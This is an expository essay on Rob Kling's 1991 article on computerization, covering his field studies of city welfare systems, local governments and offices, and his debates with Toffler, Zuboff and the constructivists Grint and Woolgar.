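# Rob Kling's "Computerization and Social Transformations" (1991)

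## Kling's question and the accounts of a computer revolution he disputed

Rob Kling (1944–2003) was an American computer scientist who spent three decades studying how adopting computers affects people and organizations. By the late 1980s, many journalists, business writers and academics took it for granted that computers were bringing about a social revolution. In "Computerization and Social Transformations", a 1991 article in *Science, Technology and Human Values*, Kling asked whether they were right and how anyone could tell. He used "computerization" to mean the introduction and use of computer systems in a social setting, together with the accompanying changes in work and organization. After about twenty years of field research, he thought that computerization could transform social life, that it did so unevenly, and that claims of a revolution went well beyond the evidence.

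Kling came to the subject from artificial intelligence. According to Haigh's obituary, *Rob Kling* (2003), he wrote his Stanford doctorate on reasoning by analogy under Edward Feigenbaum, taught at Wisconsin, moved to the University of California, Irvine, in 1973 and left for Indiana University in 1996. He went to Irvine, then a new campus, partly because Julian Feldman, who chaired its computer science department, agreed to let him work on the social side of computing (King 2004, *Rob Kling and the Irvine School*). He soon joined Kenneth Kraemer, a city planner by training who already studied computers in government agencies, and James Danziger, a political scientist. The three set up a large study of computing in American city governments with money from the National Science Foundation. John King joined the study as a graduate student, and Suzanne Iacono, also a graduate student, worked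 with Kling on a later project about routine computer use. Kraemer and King called the group the Irvine School in *Social analysis in MIS* (1989).

The project's members had different aims. Kraemer (2004) recalls in *Rob Kling remembered* that he himself wanted to find the policies that made computing succeed in a city, while Danziger studied who got what and Kling asked how computers affected people's working lives. Kling also distrusted the project's surveys. City executives, and later some 2,500 city employees, gave very favorable answers, but his own interviews were often less positive, so he suspected the respondents of repeating what they had read in the press. Still, King describes him as "a technologist at heart" who believed in technology's potential for good but would not substitute that belief for facts.

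Others had criticized computing before Kling, and Haigh remembers him more for building an academic field than for any one classic book. In the 1990s Kling promoted the name "social informatics" for this field. *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* (Kling, 1999) defined it as the interdisciplinary study of the design, uses and consequences of information technologies in their institutional and cultural contexts.

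*Computerization and social transformations* (1991) grew out of Kling's keynote address at the November 1989 annual conference of the Society for the Social Studies of Science. The University of California's eScholarship repository carries the essay as Irvine Technical Report 92-41. His audience shaped the argument. Sociologists of technology at the time mostly studied how inventors, engineers and firms arrive at a design. Kling told them that the social consequences of computers depend heavily on how the systems are consumed, "not just produced or disseminated". His reasoning can be reconstructed with a hypothetical case in which a vendor sells the same accounting package to a hundred offices. If the package upsets the balance of power in one office and changes nothing in the next, the history of its design can't explain the difference, because that history is the same for both. The explanation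 has to lie in what happened after delivery.

Kling had a second reason to look at use. He observed that professional magazines and the mass media were full of the word "revolution", but researchers who ran careful empirical studies often had trouble finding large social changes. (He and Iacono also studied the organized enthusiasm behind such talk, which they called computerization movements.) Either the researchers were looking in the wrong places or the writers were describing changes that had not happened. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what a transformation would look like.

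### What Kling meant by a transformation

In *On Rob Kling*, Robbin and Day quote Kling's question: to what extent could "computer-based technologies play key roles in restructuring major social relationships"? He meant relationships between persons, between groups and between institutions. Kling used "social transformation" to mean the restructuring of such relationships, not new equipment or faster work.

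Kling wrote that a computer system can restructure a relationship by changing what information is available, who has access to it, what it costs to organize, and who depends on whom for key resources.

An imaginary hardware wholesaler with a dozen branches puts its stock records on a central computer. Head office can now see which goods are unsold in each branch on a given day, information that nobody had before. Its buyers no longer have to telephone the branch manager, who used to decide what to tell them. Comparing all twelve branches takes minutes instead of a week of a clerk's time, so someone now does it. The branches also come to rely on the programmers who keep the system running, with whom they previously had no dealings.

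Kling allowed for three outcomes from such a system. If the branch managers used to run their stores almost as independent businesses, and head office uses the daily figures to take purchasing away from them, the system has helped to transform a relationship. If head office dictated the orders all along, the figures only strengthen its control, and the outcome is reinforcement. If the clerks type in what they used to write by hand while everyone goes on ordering as before, the influence on social relationships is negligible. Kling called a change "procedural" if it altered how people carry out tasks but left their main relationships alone. Such a change can still save a good deal of time and money.

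Kling contrasted restructured relationships with reinforced ones, and with changes that are merely procedural. Later summaries often present this as a contrast between "incremental" and "transformational" change, but those terms are not Kling's, and they describe the size of a change. The difference affects how one reads the evidence, because reinforcement need not be small. A computer system that doubled the influence of a mayor who already ran the city would have a large effect, and it would leave the old order more firmly in place.

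### The rival accounts

The futurist Alvin Toffler gave the most sweeping account of the revolution. In *The Third Wave*, Toffler (1980) divided history into three waves of change. The agricultural wave took thousands of years and the industrial wave three hundred, and he thought the third would probably be complete within a few decades. Computers were one part of the third wave, alongside renewable energy, new kinds of family and media aimed at smaller audiences.

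In Toffler's account, early societies kept their shared memory in people's minds, where it was active but small. Industrial societies moved it into libraries and filing cabinets, which made it vast but inert, because a page does nothing until somebody reads it. Computers process what they store, so social memory could for the first time be both large and active. Toffler also thought that computers could keep track of many more causes than a human mind can. He saw this as useful for problems like urban decay, where the housing expert blames old buildings, the transport expert blames the lack of mass transit, and nobody manages to consider all the factors together.

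He expected these powers to spread widely because small, cheap machines were already taking over work from the big central ones. He raised the worry that a government might use the networks to watch everyone, but suggested that intelligence scattered throughout the environment might weaken a totalitarian state.

Toffler acknowledged in the introduction that the book "is not an objective forecast" and made no pretense to scientific proof, though he also said that it rested on "massive evidence". The first edition calls the computer the key to an "evolutionary advance", but Kling's quotation has "revolutionary", either through a slip or because he used another printing. The difference hardly misrepresents Toffler, who ends the same chapter by announcing a revolution in the "info-sphere", his name for a society's means of communication.

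More sober observers made similar claims. In *Automation of America Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment advised the US Congress that office computers were bringing about "fundamental changes" in employment patterns, the skills white-collar work requires and the quality of working life.

Paul Strassmann, a manager who had been responsible for computing at Xerox, argued in *Information Payoff* (1985) that information technology opens a period of history as distinct as industrialism. Industrial firms prospered by dividing work into narrow specialties. Strassmann thought this approach would fail in a service economy, because customers do not come with their medical or legal problems sorted by specialty. He expected software to give generalists access to specialists' knowledge, and their jobs to become richer and include continual training. He thought most companies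 used their computers poorly. In his view, hierarchical companies added computers to overhead costs that were already exorbitant, and their results got worse. He expected the market to drive these companies out of business, and he also left it to the market to settle questions of power.

*In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), by Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, examines how computers change work. It draws on five years of research in eight organizations, including a pharmaceutical company, a bank in Brazil and a Bell telephone company. Earlier machinery replaced human effort. A computer can do that too, but it can also turn activities, objects and events into information, a process Zuboff named "informating", according to her website. Work becomes more abstract because someone who used to judge a process by physical cues now has to interpret data on a screen. According to the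 *Los Angeles Times* review (1988), Zuboff believed that the pursuit of efficiency would in the long run lead most companies to involve employees in discussion and problem-solving, and that the line between managerial and blue-collar jobs should fade. The *Publishers Weekly* review noted that she considered the optimistic outcome far from inevitable. Kling's summary presents her position as less open than that.

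Harley Shaiken and David Noble also saw a transformation, but they thought it was mostly bad. Shaiken, a former machinist who had become a research associate at MIT, wrote *Work Transformed* about factory automation. He worried about deskilling, the breaking up of skilled jobs into simpler ones that managers can supervise more closely. Kirkus Reviews summarized his thesis as saying that some of the new technology could free workers' creativity, but under existing conditions companies put profit first and managers used the machines to dominate the workplace. Noble, a historian, supported the argument with a detailed case study in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers could automate a machine tool by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having programmers write the instructions in an office. Industry chose the second method, and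 Noble argued that it did so largely because this moved control of the work from the shop floor to management. His account is a serious rival to Toffler's because it explains why a technology with several possible uses keeps serving the same people.

Unlike nearly everyone else, the sociologist James Beniger (1986) traced the information society to the nineteenth century, in *The Control Revolution*. Industrialization sped up the flow of materials through the economy until the means of keeping track of it fell behind, which Beniger called a crisis of control. Managers and engineers responded with new ways to process information, which for him included bureaucracy, advertising and product standardization as well as mechanical devices. According to a summary by the reviewer Cosma Shalizi, the process began with the railroads of the 1830s and took off after 1880. Beniger wrote that computers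 were "merely the latest installment" of it. He still called the development a revolution, and compared its importance for the twentieth century with that of the Industrial Revolution for the nineteenth.

### Kling's objections and his test

Kling objected that these writers selected evidence to fit their story, explained every change by a single logic, and offered no test of what would count as a revolution.

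One example of the problem with evidence is Toffler's visit, in *The Third Wave*, to a Hewlett-Packard plant in Colorado Springs, which he chose because he had heard that it was among the most advanced in the world. The plant had 1,700 employees, about 40 percent of them engineers, programmers, technicians, clerks or managers. They could choose their own hours within limits, dressed as they wished and talked to managers without worrying about rank. Toffler, who had once worked in a foundry and on an assembly line, was impressed, and the contrast he draws is real. But he could not learn how ordinary plants were changing from one he had picked for being advanced. Nor could he separate the influence of computers from that of Hewlett-Packard's management or its unusually educated workforce. The book also cites 300,000 home computers in America and annual spending on distributed data processing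 that was projected to grow from $300 million in 1977 to $3 billion in 1982. Those figures show how fast the machines were spreading, which Kling had no reason to deny, but they are not evidence about relationships.

Toffler regarded the breakup of the nuclear family, the energy crisis, cable television, religious cults and separatism in Quebec as parts of one phenomenon with a single logic. Critics of capitalism could be just as uniform in their explanations. In *Reading "All About" Computerization*, a companion piece on how authors write about the subject, Kling describes a darker and less common literature in which any likely form of computerization adds to human misery. Theorists who attribute every installation to managers' wish for domination must explain away a case in which clerks gained some discretion, when it ought to count against the theory.

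This objection applies more strongly to some accounts than to others. Shaiken tied his pessimism to existing conditions, and Zuboff made her hopes depend on what managers chose to do, so both left room for the variety that Kling wanted. Kling made an exception for Beniger, acknowledging his scholarly care. One could still criticize Beniger for relying on a single logic, because he extends the idea of control from the living cell to the national economy. But his history names periods and industries, so other historians can check it.

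In place of the grand accounts Kling wanted claims that someone could examine. A careful case for a transformation has to specify:

- which social relations changed;
- at what level of social life they changed;
- under what conditions;
- what did not change.

The Colorado Springs plant illustrates how these demands apply to a claim. Easy conversation between assemblers and engineers is a different relation from the setting of wages, which Toffler does not report on. The level also matters, because people at neighboring benches may deal with each other as equals while the chain of command above them stays unchanged. The conditions would include the company's policy on hours and its line of business, since it made electronic instruments in runs as small as fifty. An enthusiast is most likely to skip the last item on the list, but Toffler, to his credit, partly addressed it by remarking that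 even at this plant some people gave orders and others took them. On Kling's definition, that remark deserves as much weight as the flexible hours.

The test has its own weakness. It suits offices and factories that a researcher can visit for a few weeks or follow for some years, but the changes Beniger describes took decades and affected many industries at once. Someone who interviewed railroad clerks in 1875 might have learned only that they had new forms to fill in.

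John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who taught at Stanford, had raised a related difficulty in a note on an earlier survey article by Kling. In *Social Consequences of Computer Technology*, McCarthy (1980) agreed that the computer revolution "hasn't happened yet", despite announcements since the 1950s, but thought it was getting started. He expected its main effects to come from uses that people had not yet invented, so any analysis had to be incomplete. Kling had written that rapid development of a poorly understood technology could hardly serve the public best. McCarthy answered that people understand the long-term consequences of every action poorly and have to decide anyway, and that the same warning could be given about eating ice cream.

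Kling and McCarthy agreed more than their tone suggests. Both traced the effects of computers to what people do with them, and neither thought the computer revolution had arrived. McCarthy was content to let buyers find out the rest for themselves, but Kling believed that researchers could learn a good deal by watching organizations that already had computers. By 1989, he and his colleagues had been doing so for about fifteen years.

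## What the field studies found

Kling based the essay on cases he and his colleagues had studied in person. The first was a welfare system that the press had already called a success.

### Riverville's welfare computer

"Riverville" is Kling's pseudonym for an American industrial city of 170,000 people, which Kraemer identifies as Chattanooga, Tennessee. About a fifth of its families lived in poverty, and some 150 public and private agencies offered them help. The city's computer system, the Urban Management Information System (UMIS), was supposed to follow each client from agency to agency, get rid of duplicate records and services, and show managers what their money bought. About ten published articles presented it as a success, including a 1972 *Christian Science Monitor* article headlined "Computer makes welfare hum".

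A family in need applied at one of five neighborhood centers, where a worker registered the household and listed agencies that could help. Participating agencies sent back a form on each client, and their staff filled in a card for every service they gave. The computer turned the cards into monthly reports for the agency heads. The mayor, elected in 1971, had reason to want such reports. When he saw in an earlier version of the system that the city's rat control program had killed 500 rats, he remarked that he had thought steak was expensive. That version counted rats killed as if they were clients served.

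Kling's *Automating a service bureaucracy* (1977) described a much patchier system than the magazines did. The state welfare department received about a fifth of the centers' referrals but refused to take part because it had its own computer system. Caseworkers seldom consulted the UMIS files because they could not learn from an entry such as "counseling" what the session had been about. They kept their own records as well as filling in the cards. One agency head found that UMIS credited her typist with several intake interviews, because a worker at a neighborhood center, hurrying to hand in a batch of forms, had entered staff numbers at random. The director of UMIS knew that the articles were wrong but could not stop them: "We don't know who initiates them, but the story doesn't change."

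Kling concluded in the 1991 essay that UMIS had not reduced paperwork, yet the city put another $200,000 into it. He attributed the further spending to the city's dealings with the federal government, which paid for many of the programs. The head of a transport service for the poor told him that federal auditors used to assume the service inflated its hand counts of trips, but treated computer counts as the starting point for discussion. Kling saw no reason to think the computer counts were more accurate. The main finding of a later report on the same case, *Automated welfare client-tracking and service integration*, was that UMIS did more to make the agencies attractive to funders than to make them efficient.

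The agencies coordinated their work better than before, but Kling mostly credited the mayor, who in 1972 had put all but one of the city-supported agencies under a single division. The computer had therefore restructured very little. In this case, the auditors' new trust in the agencies' figures came closest to a changed relationship.

Kling is harder on UMIS in the essay than he was in his 1977 report, which listed some real savings. Clients of the participating agencies no longer filled in a separate application for each one, and UMIS produced statistics that had previously taken several clerks three or four days a month to compile. These changes reduced paperwork, even if caseworkers got none of the benefit. He also admitted that his analysis was "much weaker" than a before-and-after study or a comparison with another city would have been. Nobody had recorded how the agencies worked before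 UMIS, so he compared the system with the promises in its project documents, and almost any ambitious project falls short of its promises. The amount of fieldwork is also unclear. The essay mentions a week in 1974 and another in 1975, but the report mentions a two-day visit.

The computer industry disliked the paper for other reasons. According to Kraemer, Kling had used a glowing IBM brochure about the system as his "straw man", and two industry members of the project's advisory committee threatened to resign unless the researchers changed the text. Kling removed the openly critical language. Kraemer thought this changed the style but not the substance.

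### Who gained in city hall

Riverville was an early case study for the Urban Information Systems project (URBIS), the study of local governments that Kling had joined at Irvine. The project ran from 1973 to 1978, and one of its main questions was who gains power when a city government computerizes.

Kling's essay distinguishes four models of power. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The interests served by technological reform*, tested five hypotheses:

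- professional managers gain, because they run the administration and can watch their subordinates more closely;
- technical experts gain, because only they understand the systems;
- elected politicians gain, because they have formal authority over everyone else;
- all of these groups influence decisions about computing, and all of them benefit;
- whoever already dominates the government gets control of the computers and uses them to strengthen that position.

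Under the last hypothesis, reinforcement politics, who benefits from computers varies from city to city. One would expect computers to help the city manager where a professional manager runs the city, the mayor where the mayor is strong, and the departments where they have autonomy.

Kraemer and Dutton used data collected in 1976 from 42 cities of more than 50,000 people. Officials filled in questionnaires, and the researchers who visited each city answered a fixed set of questions about whose influence had changed. The results favored reinforcement, and Kling regarded URBIS as the most systematic support for it. The shifts in influence were probably smaller than earlier writers had predicted. Many cities had data banks about their population and economy, but any given kind of official routinely used the data banks in only about a tenth of those cities. Still, Kraemer, Danziger and Dutton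 reported in *Automated Information Systems and Urban Decision Making*, using data from 40 cities, that some types of decision makers found the systems significantly useful.

A study at one point in time can show that powerful officials control the computers more easily than it can show that the computers made them more powerful. Kraemer and Dutton acknowledged that they had single observations of a process that takes years. The reasoning can also become circular, because a researcher who judges which officials dominate a city after learning who controls its computers will find reinforcement nearly everywhere. Using the city's form of government to identify those officials partly guards against this, since researchers can look it up beforehand. The group later made reinforcement politics the theme of its main book, *Computers and politics* (1982), and reworked its earlier papers to fit that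 framework, so the book is not really an independent test.

In *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling (1985) asked what local governments had chosen to computerize. The project had sent questionnaires to more than 700 cities and counties, and about 80 percent replied. Kraemer and Kling listed 264 applications that at least one local government had used, and sorted them by whether they served the public directly or supported the administration, and by how much control they gave over citizens or employees. They then compared the systems governments actually had with the full list, which represented what a government would get if it chose at random.

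| Kind of application | Example | Share of the full list | Share of systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the public, high control | processing traffic tickets | 20% | about 20% |
| Serves the public, low control | dispatching fire trucks | 19% | about 12% |
| Supports administration, high control | controlling expenditure | 21% | about 17% |
| Supports administration, low control | payroll | 40% | 51% |

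(The high-control figures in the last column follow by subtraction from the totals that Kraemer and Kling give.)

Kraemer and Kling concluded that local governments used computers more for control and efficiency than to serve citizens. The claim about service is well supported, since systems that simply helped the public were scarcer than chance would predict. The claim about control is weaker. Most public-facing systems were for control, but control systems made up about 37 percent of all systems in use, compared with 41 percent of the list. Governments instead bought disproportionately many systems for payroll and routine record-keeping. Kraemer and Kling note that these tasks are the easiest to computerize and bring benefits soonest. A city that automates its payroll for that reason changes its procedures but doesn't necessarily give anyone more power.

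### Two offices

URBIS dealt with officials. To study the effect on clerks, Kling compared offices in two companies, Coast Pharmaceutical and Western Mortgage. Managers at Coast treated a new computer system as a chance to reorganize the work. They redefined the clerks' jobs and raised their pay, and the clerks helped design the system. Managers at Western Mortgage treated their new system as just a substitute for what it replaced. In Kling's terms, the change at Western Mortgage was close to purely procedural, while at Coast the clerks' relationship with the company had changed.

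Kling also used the offices to argue against Zuboff's thesis that computerization makes work more abstract, because he did not think this had happened to the clerks. The thesis is easiest to believe of factory operators, who lose the physical signs they used to rely on. Mortgage clerks never had such signs. Whether a late payment appears as a figure on paper or on a screen, the clerk has to know what it means.

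A defender of Zuboff could reply that paper has physical signs too. A clerk can see how high the pile is, recognize a colleague's handwriting, or notice a note clipped to the file. Kling seems to be right that these jobs were already abstract if "abstract" means working with symbols. But a computer could well make clerical work more abstract in another sense, by causing clerks to lose touch with the people and events behind the symbols. To find out, one would have to ask the clerks what they could no longer see.

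The comparison shows that a new computer system does not lead to one fixed outcome for clerks. It can't show that management made the difference, because one company handled drugs and the other loans, so the two offices had different work and different systems. Someone who believes that technology determines the outcome could say that Coast had the better system. Comparing two branches of one company with the same software and different managers would have been a much stronger test.

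### PRINTCO and the computerization movements

PRINTCO, a manufacturer of computer printers, managed its inventory with a material requirements planning system. Such a system uses the production schedule, the list of parts in each product, and the stock on hand to work out what to order and when. Staff at PRINTCO could recite the system's benefits but had not documented them. Kling found that the system had brought real shifts in discipline and power, which were missing from the official literature on these systems.

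The discipline is needed because the calculation is only as accurate as the stock records. A worker who takes a handful of parts without recording it makes the next order wrong, so somebody has to guard the stockroom, count the shelves and get the engineers to report every design change. The people who run the schedule gain a say in how other departments work, though those departments used to manage their own affairs. Kling had found that the Riverville system was valued for reasons its publicity left out, and at PRINTCO the publicity also left out some of the main effects.

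In *The Politics of Efficiency*, Kling and Iacono followed a coalition that dominated computing in one organization. Some of its campaigns failed. At one stage it gave up substantial control over computing resources in what they call a local "micro-revolution", then took it back once it realized how much it had given up. In time everyone took the coalition's arrangements for granted. Kling and Iacono concluded that computer systems develop "through the energies of their promoters" rather than through a life of their own.

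A coalition inside one company can explain why the company keeps its system, but not why people there list the same benefits as people in other companies, if few of them have measured any. The list must come from outside, through professional societies, consultants, vendors and trade magazines. Kling and Iacono therefore began to treat these promoters as a social movement. *The mobilization of support for computerization* (1988) describes computerization movements, whose advocates present a form of computing as the way to a better social order. Researchers can study their beliefs, organizations and recruitment, as with other social movements. The paper identifies such movements in five areas: urban information systems, artificial intelligence, computer-based education, office automation and personal computing.

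They attributed five beliefs to all of them:

- Computing is central to a reformed world.
- Better computing can reform society further.
- More computing is better than less, and there is no limit in principle to where it is appropriate.
- Nobody loses from computerization.
- Uncooperative people are the main obstacle to social reform through computing.

Riverville had already provided examples of the last two. Its caseworkers lost out because they filled in the forms and got little back, while managers received the reports with almost no effort. Kling also complained in 1977 that advocates of such systems usually dismissed an agency's objections as petty bureaucracy. But the state welfare department had a good reason to stay out, since joining would have meant either keeping duplicate records in its Riverville office or changing its conventions across the whole state.

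The movements rely on what Kling called technological utopianism, writing that presents one technology as the key to an ideal society. The manufacturer's brochure for UMIS is a mild example. It described the computer and the city's whole welfare program as one "system" and credited that system with attacking the causes of people's dependency. An agency head who had seen the company's demonstration near Washington recalled, rather wistfully, "They painted a real dream world which they said could be ours."

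The idea of a computerization movement has been influential. According to a review in the web magazine Ariadne, most of the papers in a later collection build on the 1988 article, and Iacono and Kling extended the analysis to the Internet. *Revising the Conceptualization of Computerization Movements* argues that the original concept is too narrow for the range of movements that exist, and that no single standard of success suits them all. A more basic limit is that knowing how a belief spread does not show whether it is true. Enthusiasts are sometimes right, so Kling still needed the case studies to judge their claims.

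### Kling's own selection of evidence

Kling's complaint about selected evidence can also be made against Kling. Toffler used a showcase factory, but Kling went to Riverville after the press had praised its system, which could easily fall short of such a reputation. Most of his cases came from his own research group, and nearly all of them took place inside organizations, so they provide little evidence about Toffler's larger predictions for families, the media and political life. Kraemer and Dutton noted that their study did not measure whether computers had changed city governments' influence over the public.

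Kling's way of interviewing may have tilted the results as well. When people told him they liked their computers, he asked why, how the machines affected their dealings with others, and whether anything about the machines caused problems. Kraemer, who sat in on some of these interviews, at first thought Kling was "badgering the witness" but later saw the questions as a way to get past stock answers. In a later survey of his own, Kling labeled the ends of the answer scale "YES! YES! YES!" and "NO! NO! NO!" to draw people away from the middle, but this did not work particularly well. A researcher who doubts favorable answers and presses for unfavorable ones will find more problems than one who uses a questionnaire, and without an outside measure it is hard to say which result is more accurate.

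Other researchers' work gives Kling some support. Kling and Scacchi (1982) cite studies by Kenneth Laudon and others in which the expected benefits of information systems were hard to achieve. Published accounts are also likely to be too optimistic. Kling (1996) points out in *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* that managers are usually embarrassed when a computer project goes badly, so few professional articles describe how such projects really go.

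In the same article he discusses a case from outside his group, involving Lotus Notes, a program that let people in different offices share messages and documents. The journalist David Kirkpatrick wrote in *Fortune* that software of this kind spreads power downward and upsets people near the top of a company. Wanda Orlikowski, a professor at MIT, watched a large consulting firm in the months after it installed Notes and saw nearly the reverse. Partners and support staff, whose jobs were fairly secure, were the most willing to learn the program and share what they knew. The junior consultants held back because they were competing for a few partnerships, and the firm would promote those who seemed to have expertise nobody else had.

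## Whether effects belong to the machine or to its social setting

The junior consultants who held back from Lotus Notes had the same program as every other buyer. Cases like this count against technological determinism, the view that technology by itself causes a definite kind of social change. Kling still held in the 1991 essay that technical features affect what people can do with a computer, but that the same equipment can have different consequences in different places.

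Kling's example of a feature that matters is whether database software needs a programmer. Suppose a personnel manager wants to know how many people in each department will retire within five years. If managers can query the software themselves, the answer may take ten minutes. If a programmer must write instructions for each new question, the manager has to ask the data-processing department, wait for the payroll run to finish, and let the programmers know what personnel is thinking about. The software affects who depends on whom, which Kling thought was one way a computer could restructure a relationship.

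Kling illustrates the opposite point with computer labs and payment cards. A school can reserve a room of identical machines for scheduled classes or leave it open. In a scheduled lab, the teacher can set one task for everybody, as in any other lesson. In an open lab, students can choose their own work and help each other, though those with free afternoons will probably get most of the computer time.

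A shop can take credit and debit cards through the same terminal. A credit card holder borrows from the bank and pays later, while a debit card holder pays at once from an account. If the shop charges too much, the credit card holder disputes a bill, while the debit card holder has to try to get money back.

The cards are a weaker example than the labs. The terminal may be the same, but the banks' software has to process the two payments differently, and a determinist could call that a technical difference. Whether two places have "the same equipment" depends on how much of the system one counts.

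### Web models and where to stop

In *The Web of Computing* (1982), Kling and the computer scientist Walt Scacchi had already distinguished two ways of analyzing a computer system. A discrete-entity model covers only the equipment, its processing capabilities and the formal organization around it, while a web model also includes the system's social context, support arrangements and history.

They introduced the difference with the example of a planned freeway from a city through its suburbs to a rural resort. An analyst with a discrete-entity model assumes the number of trips is fixed, adds the new road's capacity, and predicts less congestion. An analyst with a web model looks at what happened after earlier roads opened and considers that people may travel more once travel is faster. That analyst may predict more trips in total and rush-hour traffic about as slow as before. A politically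 minded analyst will also ask whose land the road crosses and who lobbied for it.

For computing, the assumptions differ as follows.

| | Discrete-entity model | Web model |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Socially neutral tools, with largely identifiable costs and benefits | An ensemble of equipment and techniques, with only partly identifiable costs and benefits, and often charged with meaning |
| Support, such as skilled staff and good procedures | Adequate, and there when people need it | Limited, and partly under other people's control |
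| "Human factors" | Separate from technical problems | Part of running the system |
| Other systems and social arrangements | The analyst can set them aside | The payoff depends on them |
| Formal goals, procedures and features | A good guide to what happens | A fair-to-poor guide |

Analysts using a discrete-entity model usually begin by asking what equipment an organization has, while those using a web model ask what people do there. The difference is greatest when a system disappoints. According to Kling and Scacchi, discrete-entity analysts then look for a separate cause, such as weak managers, a computer that was too small or users who took no interest.

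In Riverville's welfare system, a discrete-entity analyst would expect the shared file in UMIS to replace the agencies' separate files. Kling and Scacchi call this logic "direct substitution", in which a better technology replaces a worse one. When the caseworkers kept their own records anyway, the same analyst would probably recommend training.

Kling and Scacchi ask a web analyst to look at the social and political context, the organization's going concerns, and the money, skills and staff that support the system. In Riverville, the context included the auditors who trusted computer counts, the going concerns included the caseworkers' need to know what had happened to a client, and the support depended on staff who gained little from filling in cards. More training would not have changed any of this, but a record format with room for a caseworker's notes might have helped, so the web analyst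 still has reason to study the software.

The obvious difficulty with a web model is deciding where the web ends. The federal government paid for many of Riverville's programs, Congress voted the money, and voters elected Congress. Kling and Scacchi admitted that users of web models could not say precisely where the models work best. They were confident about systems that many organizations run together, such as air traffic control, and about smaller ones that three or more departments develop jointly, but this doesn't settle how far an analyst should trace the connections.

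One workable rule is to include outsiders if the system would have been built, paid for or used differently had they acted differently. By this rule, the auditors belong inside the boundary, and so does the state department, although it never joined. Readers of the admiring magazine articles belong inside only if some of them controlled funds or influenced the city. The rule requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, but at least others can dispute that judgment.

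Kling and Scacchi made discrete-entity models look weaker than they were. They listed among the models' assumptions that an organization has ample resources for all its computer projects at once, which few analysts would agree with. They also conceded that these models are sometimes useful because they require much less work.

A more serious worry is that a web analyst can explain any outcome afterwards, since a rich enough context always contains something that fits. The freeway analyst avoids this problem by making a forecast that traffic counts could prove wrong. The account of Riverville comes after the event, so it is weak evidence that web models predict better.

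### A discipline without "the social"

Kling thought that computer science encouraged the narrower kind of analysis. He charged that the field had removed "the social" from its account of itself, and cited a 1989 report, *Computing as a Discipline*, as an example. Peter Denning chaired the task force that wrote it for the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society in the United States. The task force defined computing as the systematic study of processes that describe and transform information, and said its basic question was what people can efficiently automate. It divided the field into nine areas, including algorithms, operating systems and robotics, but none covered the organizations that use computers.

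The charge is a little harsh, since the task force counted applications as part of the subject and made human-computer communication one of its nine areas. Any discipline also has to leave things out, and nobody expects metallurgists to study the steel industry. But many computer scientists do something close to redesigning their customers' offices, which metallurgists usually don't. If computer scientists learn that "organizational problems" are somebody else's business, they may judge UMIS a success because it printed its monthly reports on time.

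### The constructivist objection

Other critics thought that Kling had attributed too much to the machine. The British sociologists Steve Woolgar and Keith Grint replied to him in the same issue of the journal with *Computers and the Transformation of Social Analysis* (1991). Kling resumed the argument in 1992 with *Audiences, Narratives, and Human Values in Social Studies of Technology*, and Grint and Woolgar answered with *Computers, Guns, and Roses*, subtitled "What's Social about Being Shot?" Kling replied with *When Gunfire Shatters Bone*, objecting in its subtitle to "reducing sociotechnical systems to social relationships". Grint and Woolgar reused their question about being shot as the title of the last chapter of their 1997 book, *The Machine at Work*.

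Grint and Woolgar are social constructivists, who hold that what a technology is and does depends on how social groups interpret it and settle disputes about it. The philosopher Philip Brey distinguishes a strong version of this view from a mild one in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* (1997). Mild constructivists study how social factors shape a technology but accept that it has properties and effects, usually relative to a particular setting. Strong constructivists, among whom Brey places Woolgar, attribute no properties, powers or effects to the technology itself. They compare it to a text that people read in different ways, and they try to explain how one reading came to prevail without offering their own as the correct one.

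Their reason is a principle of symmetry taken from the sociology of science. The principle is that an analyst should explain claims people regard as true in the same way as claims they regard as false, without deciding between them. Brey gives two grounds for it. The analyst has no independent access to the world to check what engineers and users say, and strong constructivists suppose that the world plays little or no part in settling such disputes.

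This is a problem for Kling, who refused to take the word of vendors or satisfied managers about what a computer had done to an organization. He too had to rely on some source, perhaps a manual, a demonstration or an experienced user, to say that one database program needs a programmer and another does not. A constructivist can ask why he did not doubt these sources too. Even the web model begins with equipment that has "identifiable information processing capabilities". According to the publisher's description of Grint and Woolgar's book, much thinking about technology rests on this assumption that an artifact's technical capacity is given.

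Their best-known illustration is a usability test, which Bloomfield, Latham and Vurdubakis (2009) retell in *When is an Affordance?* A computer company asked a volunteer called Ruth to connect a printer to a new educational computer while its staff watched and filmed. She studied the manual and the back of the machine, could not see where the plug went, said she must be "extremely thick", and then asked one of the observers for help. The staff looked for themselves and announced that the task was impossible, because they had given her the lead for an earlier model.

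Grint and Woolgar stress identity and authority in this episode. Ruth was an outsider and doubted herself, while the staff were insiders who could speak with authority about the machine. Once they had spoken, the failure was theirs instead of hers. This is a good observation, and it also fits the auditors in Riverville.

The machine may still have contributed something. Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, reinterpreted several of the constructivists' cases, and his answer to this one was that the plug did not fit the socket. He borrowed the word "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the possibilities of action that an environment offers an animal. For example, a person can grasp an object only if two of its opposite surfaces are closer together than the span of the hand. Hutchby argued that artifacts have affordances because of their material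 form, and that these affordances limit how people can interpret the artifacts.

Bloomfield and colleagues agree that the missing socket is a necessary part of the explanation but deny that it is sufficient. Ruth kept looking because people who knew more than she did had told her the socket was there, and because she couldn't try another lead, as anyone would at home. They also object to treating affordances as properties of an object. A mailbox, for example, lets people send letters only as long as somebody maintains a postal service.

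They add a second story about plugs. During the failed Apollo 13 mission, the crew took refuge in the lunar module, where the carbon dioxide filters would not last. The command module had spare filters, but they were square and the lunar module's sockets were round. Engineers on the ground worked out how to connect them with suit hoses, plastic bags, manual covers and duct tape, and the astronauts built the connection. On this view, what people can do with an object depends on the other people and objects around it.

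All of this is an argument against the word "possess" more than against Hutchby's main point. A key opens a door only if it fits the lock, so the key alone does not have the ability to open the door. But whether it fits does not depend on how people interpret it. The Apollo engineers had to improvise because the square filters did not fit the round sockets, and no agreement among them would have removed the carbon dioxide.

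The same goes for being shot. The wound exists before the coroner reaches a verdict, though a constructivist can fairly say that people learn what a bullet did through witnesses, surgeons and coroners, and that whether the death was murder or an act of war is a social question. An analyst who had no independent way to check claims about what machines do would have reason to suspend judgment, but not to say that machines do nothing.

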